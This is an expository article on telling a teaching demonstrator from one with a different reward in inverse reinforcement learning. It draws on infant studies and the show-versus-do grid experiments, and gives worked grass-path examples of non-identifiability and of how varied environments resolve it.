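# Teaching or a different reward? Explaining exaggerated and inefficient behavior

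## Efficient action, teaching by showing, and two readings of a detour

People learn a great deal about what others want by watching what they do. Someone who crosses the kitchen and opens the fridge probably wants something inside it. Psychologists study how people draw such inferences, and computer scientists have developed a version for machines called inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior. A reward is a number for how much the demonstrator (the person or agent being observed) values a state or an action, apart from any wish to inform anyone. The inference works well when the demonstrator acts efficiently. It becomes difficult when there are deviations, which are departures from the most efficient way of reaching the visible goal, such as a detour, a repeated step or a movement larger than the job needs.

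Suppose two people are walking around a frozen pond to a cabin, and the path along the bank is the shortest way. Halfway round, the woman in front steps onto the ice, walks a few meters across it and comes back to the path. She may be showing her companion that the ice will hold, in which case she has no particular liking for ice and would have stayed on the bank if she were alone. Or she may enjoy walking on ice and would have done it alone too. Her steps are the same either way, but her companion would expect different things of her at the next pond depending on which explanation seemed right.

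### Why a detour needs explaining

The walk on the ice is puzzling only because observers expect people to take an efficient route. Babies seem to have this expectation before they can talk. *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017) reviews experiments in which infants repeatedly watched an agent jump over an obstacle to reach an object. When the experimenters took the obstacle away, the infants' looking suggested that they expected the agent to go straight to the object, even though they had seen it jump every time.

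Infants might pass that test with a simpler rule, such as that agents move in straight lines when nothing blocks them. So Liu and Spelke left a barrier in place and changed its height. Twenty infants aged six months first watched a red ball with a face leap over tall barriers, each leap matched to the barrier's height. The barrier then became very low, and the ball cleared it with either a small hop or one of the old high leaps. The infants looked at the high leap for 16.2 seconds on average and at the hop for 11.4, and longer looking usually indicates surprise. In a later experiment, the ball first leapt with nothing in its way. When a barrier then appeared, infants still expected the more efficient jump, despite having seen the ball leap needlessly.

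Twenty infants per experiment is a small sample, but other studies have found similar results. In *Better Together*, 14-month-olds looked longer (10.3 seconds versus 8.1) when an agent chose the less efficient of two ways to reach the same goal. Mascaro and Csibra (2022) extended the result to pairs of agents in *Infants expect agents to minimize the collective cost of collaborative actions*. In that study, 32 infants of the same age looked longer when each agent's own action was efficient but the combination was wasteful.

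As Liu and Spelke point out, endlessly many combinations of causes could produce any one behavior. Assuming that people act efficiently narrows the possibilities. If people take the route that gets them what they want with the least effort, then any route is evidence against the goals for which it would waste effort. A walker who turns left at a fork is probably not heading for something on the right. When no physical goal would make the route efficient, the observer has to consider other kinds of goals. Inefficiency may be a sign that the actor has some aim beyond the physical one, as Gong, Jiang and colleagues note in *Communicating through Acting*. Communication is the obvious candidate, but according to *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, observers ordinarily look for a goal in the physical world first.

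### From choices to rewards

Real people are only roughly efficient, so the assumption needs a looser form before anyone can calculate with it. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus doing*, the paper behind most of what follows, used the standard one. A state is a situation the demonstrator can be in, such as a particular square on a grid. An action takes her from one state to the next. A reward function $R$ attaches a number to each state. From these comes $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward she can expect if she takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as well as possible, usually with a small discount on rewards that arrive later. The noisy-choice rule, or Boltzmann rule, turns these totals into probabilities:

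$$P_{\text{doing}}(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the amount of noise. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the demonstrator almost always picks the best action, and when it is very large, she picks more or less at random. A literal demonstrator chooses this way, for the reward alone, without considering what anyone will infer.

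Suppose a path forks into two otherwise identical branches, one crossing an orange tile and the other a white tile. The white tile is worth 0 points. If the orange tile is worth −2 points and $\lambda$ is 1, a literal demonstrator crosses it with probability 0.12. If the orange tile is also worth 0, she crosses it half the time.

Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, proves that this is the only rule that meets two conditions when there are at least three options. Better options must get higher probabilities, and the odds between any two options must depend only on the difference in their values, regardless of what other options are available. With just two options, the second condition excludes very little, so the exponential form is closer to a convention. The argument concerns how an agent should choose, and the second condition has a known weakness. If there are eleven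 equally good replies and ten are paraphrases of one another, the rule puts about 91 percent of the probability on the paraphrases. The same problem arises with routes, since many of them differ by a single trivial turn.

Pitis also notes that doubling both $\lambda$ and every reward leaves all choice probabilities unchanged, so behavior reveals the size of a reward, such as a liking for ice, only relative to the noise. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes another restriction. The rule describes a failure to maximize reward and is not by itself a model of learning or exploration, so it doesn't cover a walker who steps onto the ice to find out whether it holds.

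To get from behavior back to reward, the observer applies Bayes' rule. Let $j$ be a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of states and actions. Its probability under a reward function is the product of the probabilities of its separate actions, and the observer's belief after seeing it is

$$b(R \mid j) \propto P(R)\,P_{\text{doing}}(j \mid R)$$

where $P(R)$ is the belief beforehand and $\propto$ means "in proportion to": the observer works out the right-hand side for every candidate reward function and scales the results so that they add up to 1. An observer who reasons like this is a literal observer, because the formula takes for granted that the demonstrator is literal. At the fork, an observer who starts out undecided about orange and sees the demonstrator cross it raises the probability that orange is safe from 0.50 to 0.81. If she takes the white branch, the probability falls only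 to 0.36. White is weak evidence, since someone who knew orange to be harmless would still take the white branch half the time.

### Choosing a route for what it will teach

That difference between strong and weak evidence is something a demonstrator can exploit. A pedagogic demonstrator, or teacher for short, chooses actions partly for what they will teach an observer. Ho and colleagues borrowed the idea from work on teaching by example. Someone who wants to get across the concept "even number" could offer 2, 2 and 2, or 2, 18 and 202. Both sets fit, but a newcomer shown the first would probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2". A good teacher picks examples that fit the truth and also fit the alternatives badly. In the corresponding formula for demonstrations,

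$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) \propto b(R \mid j)^{\alpha}$$

the chance of a trajectory rises with the belief in the true reward that it produces in a literal observer. (The scaling here runs over all the trajectories she could choose.) The exponent $\alpha$ sets how hard the teacher tries. At zero she picks trajectories at random, and as $\alpha$ grows she settles on the most convincing one.

At the fork, a literal demonstrator who knows that the orange tile is safe crosses it half the time. A teacher with $\alpha = 1$ crosses it 69 percent of the time, and one with $\alpha = 2$ crosses it 83 percent of the time. The teacher values the orange and white tiles equally, but favors orange because of what the observer will infer from her choice.

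The formula has an odd gap. The teacher's own costs appear nowhere in it except through the observer's reasoning, so a long and tiring demonstration is as good as a short one if it convinces equally well. (In practice Ho and colleagues capped the length of the trajectories and dropped very improbable ones.) Two years later, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, put the costs back. Their teacher collects, at each step,

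$$R + \kappa\,(b_{t+1} - b_t)$$

where $R$ is the ordinary reward of the step and $b_t$ is the observer's belief in the true reward at time $t$. The teaching weight $\kappa$ is how much reward the teacher would give up to raise that belief from 0 to 1. With $\kappa = 10$, a step that costs 1 point is worth taking if it raises the belief by more than 0.1. A literal demonstrator is then just the case where $\kappa$ is zero.

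### What people do when they have someone to teach

People often deviate from the most efficient action when they teach. Someone who shows a child how to tie shoes goes slowly, exaggerates the movements and repeats the important ones, as Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) observe in *Communication in Action*. After handling raw chicken, a cook may make a point of washing her hands where a novice can see. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* lists exaggeration and slowness among the characteristic marks of demonstration. But anecdotes cannot separate the effect of teaching from the habits of people who happen to teach. To separate them, experimenters have to give two groups the same task and ask only one group to teach.

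Ho and colleagues did this twice in the 2016 paper. For the first experiment, they recruited 60 people online and had them move through a small grid with three possible goal squares. All the participants knew which square held the reward. The Do group earned a bonus for reaching it. The Show group's bonus depended on how well a partner, who would see their moves and did not know the location, did on the task. Reaching the rewarded square reveals its location, so a Show participant could have moved exactly like a Do participant and the partner would still have learned where the reward was. But some paths reveal more than others along the way. For example, a player could reach one of the squares by going right and then up, or up and then right. Going up first is clearer, because a player heading for the goal in the lower right corner would also start by moving right.

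For the two goals with a clearer path, the researchers counted how many times out of three participants took it. The Show group averaged 1.82 and the Do group 1.05. The effect is sizeable, but this is a mild kind of teaching, because going up then right is the same distance as going right then up. Show participants also swerved on the way to the third goal more often than Do participants (0.83 times against 0.26), perhaps to signal that they were heading directly for it. This swerve is closer to a real deviation, but it deserves less weight because the model's predictions did not include it and the researchers tested for it only after looking at the paths.

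Teachers had more information to convey in the second experiment. Sixty new participants, 58 of whom were included in the final analysis, crossed a grid of colored tiles to reach a yellow goal worth 10 points, at 2 cents per point. White tiles were worth 0 points. Each of three other colors was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2 points), giving eight possible reward functions. Each participant played one round with each function. Participants in both groups had practiced on all eight and knew before each round which colors were safe, so they had no reason to explore. The 29 people in the Show group also learned that another person would watch their moves without seeing the points and would then have to cross a different grid.

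Showing differs from doing here because the learner has to apply the lesson to a different grid. If the learner only had to repeat the same crossing, the best lesson would be an ordinary efficient crossing to copy, as *Communication in Action* points out.

The Do group took efficient routes. The Show group walked through several safe colors, stayed on colored tiles when safe white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colors met. On average, they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times in the Do group. The entropy of their color visits, which is higher when someone spreads visits evenly over several colors, was 0.50, compared with 0.39 in the Do group. After they first stepped on a colored tile, 87 percent of their visits were to colored tiles, compared with 82 percent in the Do group.

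In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues reanalyzed the data from the same 58 people with statistics that allow for differences between participants and between the eight reward functions. The Show group again visited colored tiles more (a coefficient of 2.59 on the log-odds scale, or odds about thirteen times as high) and again varied the colors more (a difference of 0.16 in entropy). The first figure looks far larger than the gap between 87 and 82 percent, partly because the earlier measure started counting only after the first colored tile and so left out decisions to avoid color altogether. Carelessness would also increase variety, but the Show group favored tiles that were informative to an observer, a pattern the paper calls "targeted variability". In the researchers' model comparisons, a model that plans around the observer's beliefs described this behavior better than one that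 does the task with some randomness.

The theory accounts for the loops because a literal observer treats each choice as new evidence. At the orange fork, one crossing multiplies the odds that orange is safe by 4.2. If the demonstrator can return to the fork by steps that carry no information, a second crossing multiplies the odds by 4.2 again. The observer's belief that orange is safe rises from 0.50 to 0.81 after one crossing, 0.95 after two, and 0.99 after three. A literal demonstrator heading for a goal is unlikely to walk in circles, whatever orange is worth to her, but this doesn't affect the observer's belief. Bayes' rule only compares the candidate rewards with one another, so an improbability they all share cancels out.

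Whether walking in circles is worthwhile depends on the penalty for the extra steps. For a teacher with $\kappa = 10$, ignoring discounting, the second crossing is worth about 1.4 points and the third about 0.4. If she loses a point for each trip back to the fork, she goes round once more and stops. If the trips carry no penalty, the third crossing is still worthwhile, and the fourth adds a very small gain. This is why Ho and colleagues predict looping when extra steps carry almost no penalty, and why the return steps must also not suggest a false reward. For instance, stepping back from orange onto white might look like an escape from orange. Two adjacent safe colors are a better place to loop, because every crossing between them is evidence that one or the other is safe.

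In the tile task, participants lost no points for stepping on a safe tile, however often they did so, and the two groups did not differ in total reward. The Show group spent time teaching but gave up no measurable reward, so these data do not show how much reward people would give up to teach.

A later experiment, reported in *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), had pairs of players cooperate on a grid without language. The sender had to reach her own target and use only her path to tell the receiver where his was. If he found it, both earned ten points minus the number of steps in her path. When his target lay on her direct route, she could walk straight through it without taking extra steps, but then nothing distinguished it from the other squares on the way. Many senders instead stepped back and forth between his target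 and the next square. Such paths made up 21 percent of messages in one sample and 27 percent in another. Receivers found the target after 63 and 76 percent of them, compared with 42 and 29 percent of paths that merely passed through. Senders chose their own messages, so some of that gap may come from who used which path and when. Still, people clearly will give up points to deviate when doing so gets a message across, though here the message was a location, not a reward.

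In all of these studies, the researchers knew who had someone to inform because they had written the instructions. An outsider who saw one of the looping routes from the tile task without the instructions wouldn't know this. The literal observer in the model chose from eight reward functions, and in all of them a colored tile was worth either 0 or minus 2, so repeated visits to orange could only mean that orange was safe. An outsider has no such list to rule out other rewards. If every step onto orange earned a point, someone who wasn't teaching anyone would also have a good reason to loop over it. The outsider would then have to work out whether the participant was showing a partner that orange is safe or collecting points.

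## Why one demonstration fits a teacher and a different reward equally well

With the right numbers, a teacher who is neutral about orange tiles and a person who likes them make the same choices with the same probabilities. An observer who sees someone loop over the tiles therefore gets little help from studying the loops more closely to tell which one they are watching. Adding up the teacher's rewards over a whole demonstration shows why the choices match.

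### Adding up the teacher's bonuses

In the version of the theory that includes costs, Ho and colleagues give the teacher the ordinary reward of each step plus κ times the change in the learner's belief in the truth. Over a demonstration of $T$ steps, leaving out discounting, she collects

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\bigl[R_t+\kappa\,(b_{t+1}-b_t)\bigr]=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_t+\kappa\,(b_T-b_0)$$

Every belief between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the learner's belief rises from 0.5 to 0.7, falls to 0.6 and then rises to 0.9, the changes are +0.2, −0.1 and +0.3, which add up to 0.4. A teacher with κ = 10 earns 4 points for that, the same as if the belief had gone straight from 0.5 to 0.9.

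The starting belief $b_0$ is the same whatever the teacher does, so it doesn't affect her choices. A literal observer works out the final belief $b_T$ from the demonstrator's states and actions alone, so $\kappa b_T$ is a number attached to each whole trajectory, or history. Suppose a literal demonstrator doesn't care what anyone infers, but values each history at its ordinary reward plus exactly that number. She ranks the histories in the same order as the teacher, and by the same margins, so with the same amount of noise she picks each one as often as the teacher does. This holds as long as the teacher's learner starts from the same belief.

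Ho and colleagues discounted the teacher's later gains by a factor of 0.9 per step in their simulations. With discounting, the beliefs in the middle no longer cancel completely, and raising the learner's belief early is worth more than raising it late. But the total still depends only on the history, so a literal demonstrator could have tastes that match it.

Her tastes are odd because a reward, as defined so far, is assigned to a state, whereas the value of stepping onto orange now depends on her earlier steps. Ho and colleagues point out that a teacher's next move similarly depends on the learner's current belief as well as the teacher's own position. Theorists usually handle this by including everything that has happened so far in the state. That isn't necessary for a single choice between two routes, which an ordinary liking for one tile can explain.

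Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that adding a bonus to a reward never changes the best course of action if the bonus for each move equals the change in a potential, a number assigned to every state. This is like paying a hiker for every meter climbed and charging the same amount for every meter descended. All routes to the same hut then bring in the same payment, so the hiker has no reason to switch. The teacher's bonus has this form, with $\kappa b$ in place of height, but it can still affect her behavior because two routes to the same square may leave the learner with different beliefs and so earn different bonuses. She prefers the route that leaves the learner better informed.

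### The grass path

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a person who can walk over grass or pavement while a robot tries to work out whether walking on grass is allowed. Someone who is neutral about grass finds the two routes equally good, so they can teach the robot without giving up any reward. With a small change to the example, teaching would mean taking a less rewarding route.

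A walker wants to reach a gate. She can take a short route over pavement, or a detour that is one step longer and crosses one grass tile. Each extra step costs 1 point, and the noise λ is 1. With only two options, the noisy-choice rule depends on a single number $d$, the total value of the detour minus the total value of the short route:

$$P(\text{detour})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The teacher is neutral about grass and wants to show that it is allowed. The learner she has in mind is a literal observer who gives equal chances to two possibilities: grass is worth 0, or it is worth −2. If grass is worth 0, a literal walker loses 1 point by taking the detour and takes it with probability 0.269. If grass is worth −2, she loses 3 points and takes it with probability 0.047. Bayes' rule then gives the learner's belief that grass is harmless:

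$$\text{after the detour: } \frac{0.269}{0.269+0.047}=0.850 \qquad \text{after the short route: } \frac{0.731}{0.731+0.953}=0.434$$

The detour therefore leaves the learner's belief 0.416 higher than the short route would. That difference is worth 2 points to a teacher with κ = 4.81. She loses 1 point for the extra step, so the detour leaves her 1 point better off, and she takes it with probability 0.731.

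The grass lover isn't teaching anyone, but she values each grass tile at +2. After the penalty for the extra step, the detour leaves her 1 point better off, as it does the teacher, so she also takes it with probability 0.731.

| Walker | Extra step | Grass | Effect on the learner | Total, $d$ | P(detour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, dislikes grass | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 | 0.047 |
| Literal, neutral about grass | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0.269 |
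| Teacher, neutral about grass | −1 | 0 | +2 | +1 | 0.731 |
| Grass lover | −1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | 0.731 |

Suppose an observer sees the detour and wonders which of the last two walkers she is watching. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by it. Here the ratio is 0.731 / 0.731 = 1, so if she thought beforehand that there was a 30 percent chance of a teacher, she still thinks so afterwards. She would learn nothing from seeing the short route either, because both walkers take it with probability 0.269. Watching many walkers wouldn't help, because about 731 out of a thousand teachers, each with a new learner, would take the detour, and so would about 731 out of a thousand grass lovers.

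The value of 4.81 makes the tie exact, but the problem doesn't depend on that particular number. A teacher with any κ behaves like a grass lover who values the tile at 0.416 × κ. If κ is 10, for example, the matching grass lover values it at 4.16. There are mixed cases too. Someone who likes grass at +1 and is moderately keen to show that it is allowed, with κ = 2.40, also takes the detour with probability 0.731. If $g$ is the value of grass to the walker, all of these people satisfy

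$$\ln\frac{P(\text{detour})}{P(\text{short})}=-1+g+0.416\,\kappa$$

Unlimited data from walkers of one kind would determine the sum on the left-hand side, $g+0.416\,\kappa$, but not $g$ and $\kappa$ separately, so only the sum is identifiable.

Observers usually have some idea of how much people like grass and how hard teachers try, and this knowledge can make the demonstration favor one explanation. Suppose half of all teachers have κ = 4.81 and half have κ = 10, while every grass lover values the tile at +2. Teachers then take the detour 84.5 percent of the time, and the likelihood ratio rises to 1.16. But this slight advantage for the teaching explanation comes entirely from assuming that only teachers vary. If half of the grass lovers value the tile at +4.16, the ratio returns to 1.

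### Uncertain rewards without any teaching

Inverse reinforcement learning had this problem long before anyone added teachers to it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell called it degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behavior optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is equal everywhere, so every route is optimal, including the one the person took.

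Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of ambiguity about which reward explains a person's behavior. Adding the same amount to every state's reward, or measuring rewards in cents instead of dollars, never changes what anyone does, so an observer loses nothing by being unable to tell such rewards apart. A constant reward can't be ruled out either, because it is consistent with any behavior. They call these cases representational. Other rewards differ in substance but lead to the same behavior in the one environment where the observer watched the person. Amin and Singh call that ambiguity experimental, because observing the person in a different environment may remove it.

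A perfect optimizer's choices reveal only which option is best, while a noisy demonstrator's choice frequencies also reveal by how much. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey what economists and computer scientists have been able to recover from such frequencies. Even someone who knows the noisy-choice rule and all the choice probabilities learns only the differences between the values of the options in each state. The logarithm of the observed choice probability is therefore always a reward that fits perfectly. On the grass path, this reward is −0.31 for the detour and −1.31 for the short route. The difference is 1, as required, but these numbers contain no information about grass, steps or learners. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behavior determines a reward on states and actions only up to a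 potential, however rich the data.

The usual remedy is an anchor, an action in each state whose reward the observer claims to know already. For instance, setting the short route's reward to 0 fixes the detour's at +1. Rawat and Rust warn that with a wrong anchor the model still fits the observed behavior perfectly but may mispredict behavior under new conditions. On the grass path, even a correct anchor doesn't determine why the detour is worth taking. The observer learns that the detour is worth +1 overall and knows that the extra step subtracts 1, so something else must add 2. Those 2 points could come from the grass or from the learner's belief.

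### When the observer doesn't know how the person chooses

To decide where those 2 points come from, an observer has to know how the walker gets from her reward to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied the general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They call the rule that turns a reward into behavior a planner. It includes everything about how a person pursues what she wants, including her foresight, biases and mistakes. To infer the reward, an observer has to split the behavior into a planner and a reward that together produce it.

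Their first theorem is that any reward can be half of such a split. The proof takes one line: for any observed behavior, there is a planner that produces that behavior whatever reward it is given. The theorem already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every state, so further observation cannot help her, and she has to assume something about the planner.

The teacher and the grass lover are two ways of splitting the same behavior into a planner and a reward. The teacher's planner takes the learner's beliefs into account and grass is worth 0, while the grass lover's planner is literal and grass is worth +2. The theorem also permits much stranger people, such as one who values grass at −2 and extra steps at +1, and tends to choose whichever option is worse for her. The detour leaves her 1 point worse off, so she too takes it with probability 0.731.

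No one would seriously suggest that the walker is like that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that humans can judge one another's preferences only because they share "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. These assumptions rule out the woman who pursues her own misery, but not the teacher or the grass lover, because both act sensibly given what they want and people like them are familiar. Teaching adds to the general problem because an observer who assumes that the walker is reasonable still has two explanations to choose from.

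The teacher is also an easier case than the one in the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann's result depends on the planner being completely unrestricted, which is why they hold that observing the person in many environments need not help. The teacher's planner follows a definite formula, so an observer can use it to predict what she will do on other paths and with other learners. An observer who has narrowed the possibilities to a teacher and a grass lover can then look for a setting where the two would act differently. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward, at least for literal demonstrators.

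An observer who mistakes a teacher for a literal demonstrator is also likely to make a specific error, rather than infer an arbitrary reward. She infers that the teacher likes the thing he wanted to present as harmless, and the harder he tries to show that it's harmless, the stronger the liking appears.

A similar difficulty arises when people state which of two options they prefer. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers respondents who may not weigh the options carefully and may lean towards one by default. For any set of rewards and any level of attention, some pattern of default leanings reproduces the answers exactly. Because all these combinations make the answers equally likely, a Bayesian prior, a larger model or more answers of the same kind cannot recover the considered preferences on their own. The same ambiguity arises with the grass path. The log-odds of the detour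 are 1, the extra step contributes −1, and the observer can assign the remaining 2 as she likes.

### Does it help to prefer the simpler explanation?

When two theories fit equally well, people often choose the simpler one. A standard way to make this precise is to measure an explanation's complexity as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it, and to halve its prior probability for each additional bit.

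Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this problem in general. A short addition to a program that describes a sensible planner and a sensible reward turns it into one that computes the person's behavior, hands that behavior to a planner that ignores rewards, and sets every reward to zero. This useless explanation is therefore never much longer than the best sensible one. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also takes very little code, and it describes the same behavior as that of a person who wants the opposite and pursues it badly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative arguments, that sensible explanations are considerably longer because they have to specify human biases in detail. All of the results depend on the programming language, and they fail in a sufficiently contrived one.

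Excluding the useless explanations changes the comparison between the teacher and the grass lover but doesn't help the observer. Both programs contain the noisy-choice rule. The grass lover's program also contains a value for grass, while the teacher's contains κ, the learner's starting beliefs and the procedure by which the learner updates them, so the teacher's will be longer in most languages. If it is ten bits longer, the simplicity prior favors the grass lover by 1,024 to 1. Seeing the detour doesn't change these odds, because the likelihood ratio is 1.

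This prior breaks the tie, but always in favor of the grass lover. An observer with this prior would take a father for a grass lover even when he was showing his daughter where she may walk. The margin is also somewhat arbitrary, because in a language that already has a short command for "wants to inform an observer", the teacher's program could be just as short as the grass lover's. The observer needs to know how often people on paths like this one are teaching and how often they like grass, and program length is a poor guide to either.

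### How existing studies avoid the tie

Researchers have gotten around Armstrong and Mindermann's result by watching people perform tasks where the reward is already known. Any pattern in the behavior that the reward doesn't explain must then come from the planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) lists several studies that do this. Some estimate how noisy people's choices are, and one estimates drivers' skill using the knowledge that hitting obstacles is bad.

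The colored-tile experiment works the same way. Ho and colleagues set the points themselves, so nobody could loop over orange to earn points. If some participants had looped because they enjoyed orange for its own sake, the Do group should have looped as well, but it rarely did.

*Communication in Action* uses the known rewards to formally compare two models. For each participant, Ho and colleagues fitted a literal model and a larger model that adds the learner's beliefs and the wish to change them. The larger model has three extra parameters and contains the literal one as a special case, so it always fits at least as well. The test therefore checks whether it improves the fit by more than three spare parameters would by chance, which is about 3 points per person on the test's scale. In the Do group, the average improvement was 3.47, and the researchers could not reject the literal model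 (χ² = 100.78 with 87 degrees of freedom, p = 0.15). In the Show group, the average was 13.50, and they rejected the literal model (χ² = 391.60, p < 10⁻³⁹).

This is strong evidence that the Show group did not act literally for the rewards in the instructions, but it is not evidence against a literal demonstrator with other rewards, because both models used the true points. The researchers did not test a literal model that was free to make orange attractive. In the grass path example, this is like comparing the teacher only with the neutral literal walker, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.731 / 0.269 = 2.7 in the teacher's favor for each detour. Comparing her with the grass lover would give a ratio of 1.

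A good fit for the teaching model doesn't prove that someone is teaching, either. In the paper's second experiment, 80 people crossed grids where green tiles sometimes made them jump two squares. All of them knew whether the jumps on a given grid were strong or weak, and 41 of them, the Show group, also had to show this to a partner. The literal model failed in the Show group, as expected (χ² = 1,328 with 123 degrees of freedom), but it also failed in the Do group, which had no one to teach (χ² = 174 with 117 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). The teaching model's extra parameters presumably absorbed some other departure from the noisy-choice rule. The gap between the groups was still far too large to be chance, but an outsider watching one person has no second group for comparison.

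Milli and Dragan reanalyzed the tile data, where the rewards are known, to see which model described each participant better. The literal model did for 89.7 percent of the people in the Do group, and the teaching model did for 70.0 percent of those in the Show group. Even with known rewards, which make the comparison easier, the literal model better described three in ten of the people who had been asked to teach. If an observer who knows the rewards finds that the teaching model fits someone better, the odds that this person had a partner to teach rise by a factor of about 6.8 (70.0 / 10.3). If the literal model fits better, the odds fall to about a third of what they were.

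*Communication in Action* also comes closest of these studies to offering a tool for the outsider's problem. Its "uncertain pragmatic observer" is a model that infers the values of the colors and, at the same time, whether the demonstrator is trying to inform anyone. When Ho and colleagues gave it the routes that participants had taken, it assigned a higher probability to informative intent for the Show group than for the Do group. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimated effect was 0.09 in the tile task and 0.17 in the jumping task. Both effects are statistically clear, although the one for the tiles is small.

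In the tile task, this observer has an easier job than the outsider, because none of the task's eight reward functions makes a color attractive. On the grass path, an observer who knows that grass is worth 0 and considers a teacher and a literal walker equally likely would raise the probability of a teacher from 0.50 to 0.73 after one detour. If she adds the grass lover and starts with one third on each, the detour lowers the probability of the neutral literal walker to 0.16 and raises the probabilities of the teacher and the grass lover to 0.42 each. In Ho and colleagues' follow-up experiment, participants who watched the recorded routes also had no option for a color that the demonstrator enjoyed. They could only judge each color "safe" or "dangerous".

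One analysis in *Showing versus doing* might have escaped this limit if it had allowed the grass lover's explanation, in which the safe colors have positive values. Ho and colleagues fed the routes into a standard inverse reinforcement learning program that assumes a literal demonstrator and can choose from a continuous range of tile values instead of just 0 and −2. The program recovered the true rewards better from the Show group's routes than from the Do group's. But the researchers required the value of every tile except the goal to be zero or less, so the analysis could not test whether the grass lover's explanation would appear in real data.

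That restriction may explain part of the program's success. Suppose the same kind of program receives the routes of many grass-path teachers, 73.1 percent of whom take the detour. Without a ceiling, its best estimate for grass is +2, the grass lover's value. With a ceiling at 0, the estimate stops at 0, the true value. Something similar could have happened with the safe tiles, since a program that assumes literal behavior would infer that someone who keeps returning to orange on the way to a goal values orange. Ho and colleagues have made data and code for the tile task public, so anyone could test this by repeating the fit without the ceiling.

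## What watching the same person in different settings can show

The teacher and the grass lover act alike on the grass path, but that path has only one grass tile and one extra step. Someone who likes grass should like it on any path. A teacher has no such liking, and the length of her detour depends on what her learner could still get wrong. An observer who watches the same walker on other paths may therefore see a difference, although some paths are much better for this than others.

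### Longer detours and more grass

Suppose the grass lover still values each tile at +2 and the teacher still has κ = 4.81. On every walk, the teacher still has a new learner who is unsure whether grass is worth 0 or −2.

Making the detour three steps longer than the short route, still with one grass tile, would do little to distinguish a teacher from a grass lover. The grass lover would lose 3 points for the extra steps and gain 2 for the grass, so she would take the detour with probability 0.269. If the teacher took it, the learner's belief that grass is harmless would be 0.876, compared with 0.490 after the short route. The teacher values that difference at 1.86 points, so the detour would leave her 1.14 points worse off, and she would take it with probability 0.242. Because the two probabilities are so close, an observer would have to watch about 1,600 such walks, on average, before the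 evidence favored the right explanation by 20 to 1.

Extra steps are a poor test because they take the same number of points from the teacher and the grass lover. They help distinguish the two only because they slightly change how much the detour teaches. Even on an extremely long detour, the lesson would be worth 1.83 points to the teacher, close to the grass lover's 2.

Adding grass works better. Suppose the detour is still one step longer but crosses three grass tiles. The grass lover now gains 6 points and loses 1, and takes the detour with probability 0.993. The teacher takes it with probability 0.853. Each tile adds to the grass lover's reward, but tiles after the first teach the learner little. One tile raises the learner's belief that grass is harmless to 0.850, three raise it to 0.997, and it cannot exceed 1. However many grass tiles the detour crosses, this teacher would take it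 at most about 86 percent of the time.

If the walker refuses the three-tile detour, the likelihood ratio is about 22 to 1 in favor of the teacher, because a grass lover would hardly ever refuse it. If she takes it, the ratio favors the grass lover, but only by 1.16 to 1. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 would take about 9 walks on average if she is a teacher and 23 if she is a grass lover.

The best test combines the two changes, with enough grass to attract the grass lover and enough extra steps to put off the teacher. With three grass tiles and five extra steps, the grass lover still comes out 1 point ahead, but the teacher loses 5 points to give a lesson worth 2.40. Two or three walks would then usually be enough to tell the two apart.

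| Detour | Grass lover takes it | Teacher takes it | Value per tile that would explain the teacher's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grass tile, 1 extra step | 0.731 | 0.731 | 2.00 |
| 1 grass tile, 3 extra steps | 0.269 | 0.242 | 1.86 |
| 3 grass tiles, 1 extra step | 0.993 | 0.853 | 0.92 |
| 3 grass tiles, 5 extra steps | 0.731 | 0.069 | 0.80 |

### Recovering a reward from several environments

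On the original path, unlimited data fix only the sum $g + 0.416\,\kappa$, where $g$ is the value of grass to the walker. The path with three grass tiles and one extra step supplies a second equation:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{detour})}{P(\text{short})}=-1+3g+0.574\,\kappa$$

The two equations have a single solution, so an observer who knows how often the walker takes each detour can work out both how much she likes grass and how keen she is to teach. The path with one tile and three extra steps also gives a second equation, but it contains $g + 0.387\,\kappa$, which is nearly the same sum as before. With that path, an error of 0.1 in one of the measured log-odds would shift the estimate of κ by 3.4. With the three-tile path, the same error would shift it by at most 0.45.

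To write down these equations, the observer must already know the penalty for each step, the amount of noise, the learner's starting belief and the formula the teacher uses to choose. Most published results on watching people in several environments make the simpler assumption that the person is literal and that the observer knows how that person turns a reward into choices.

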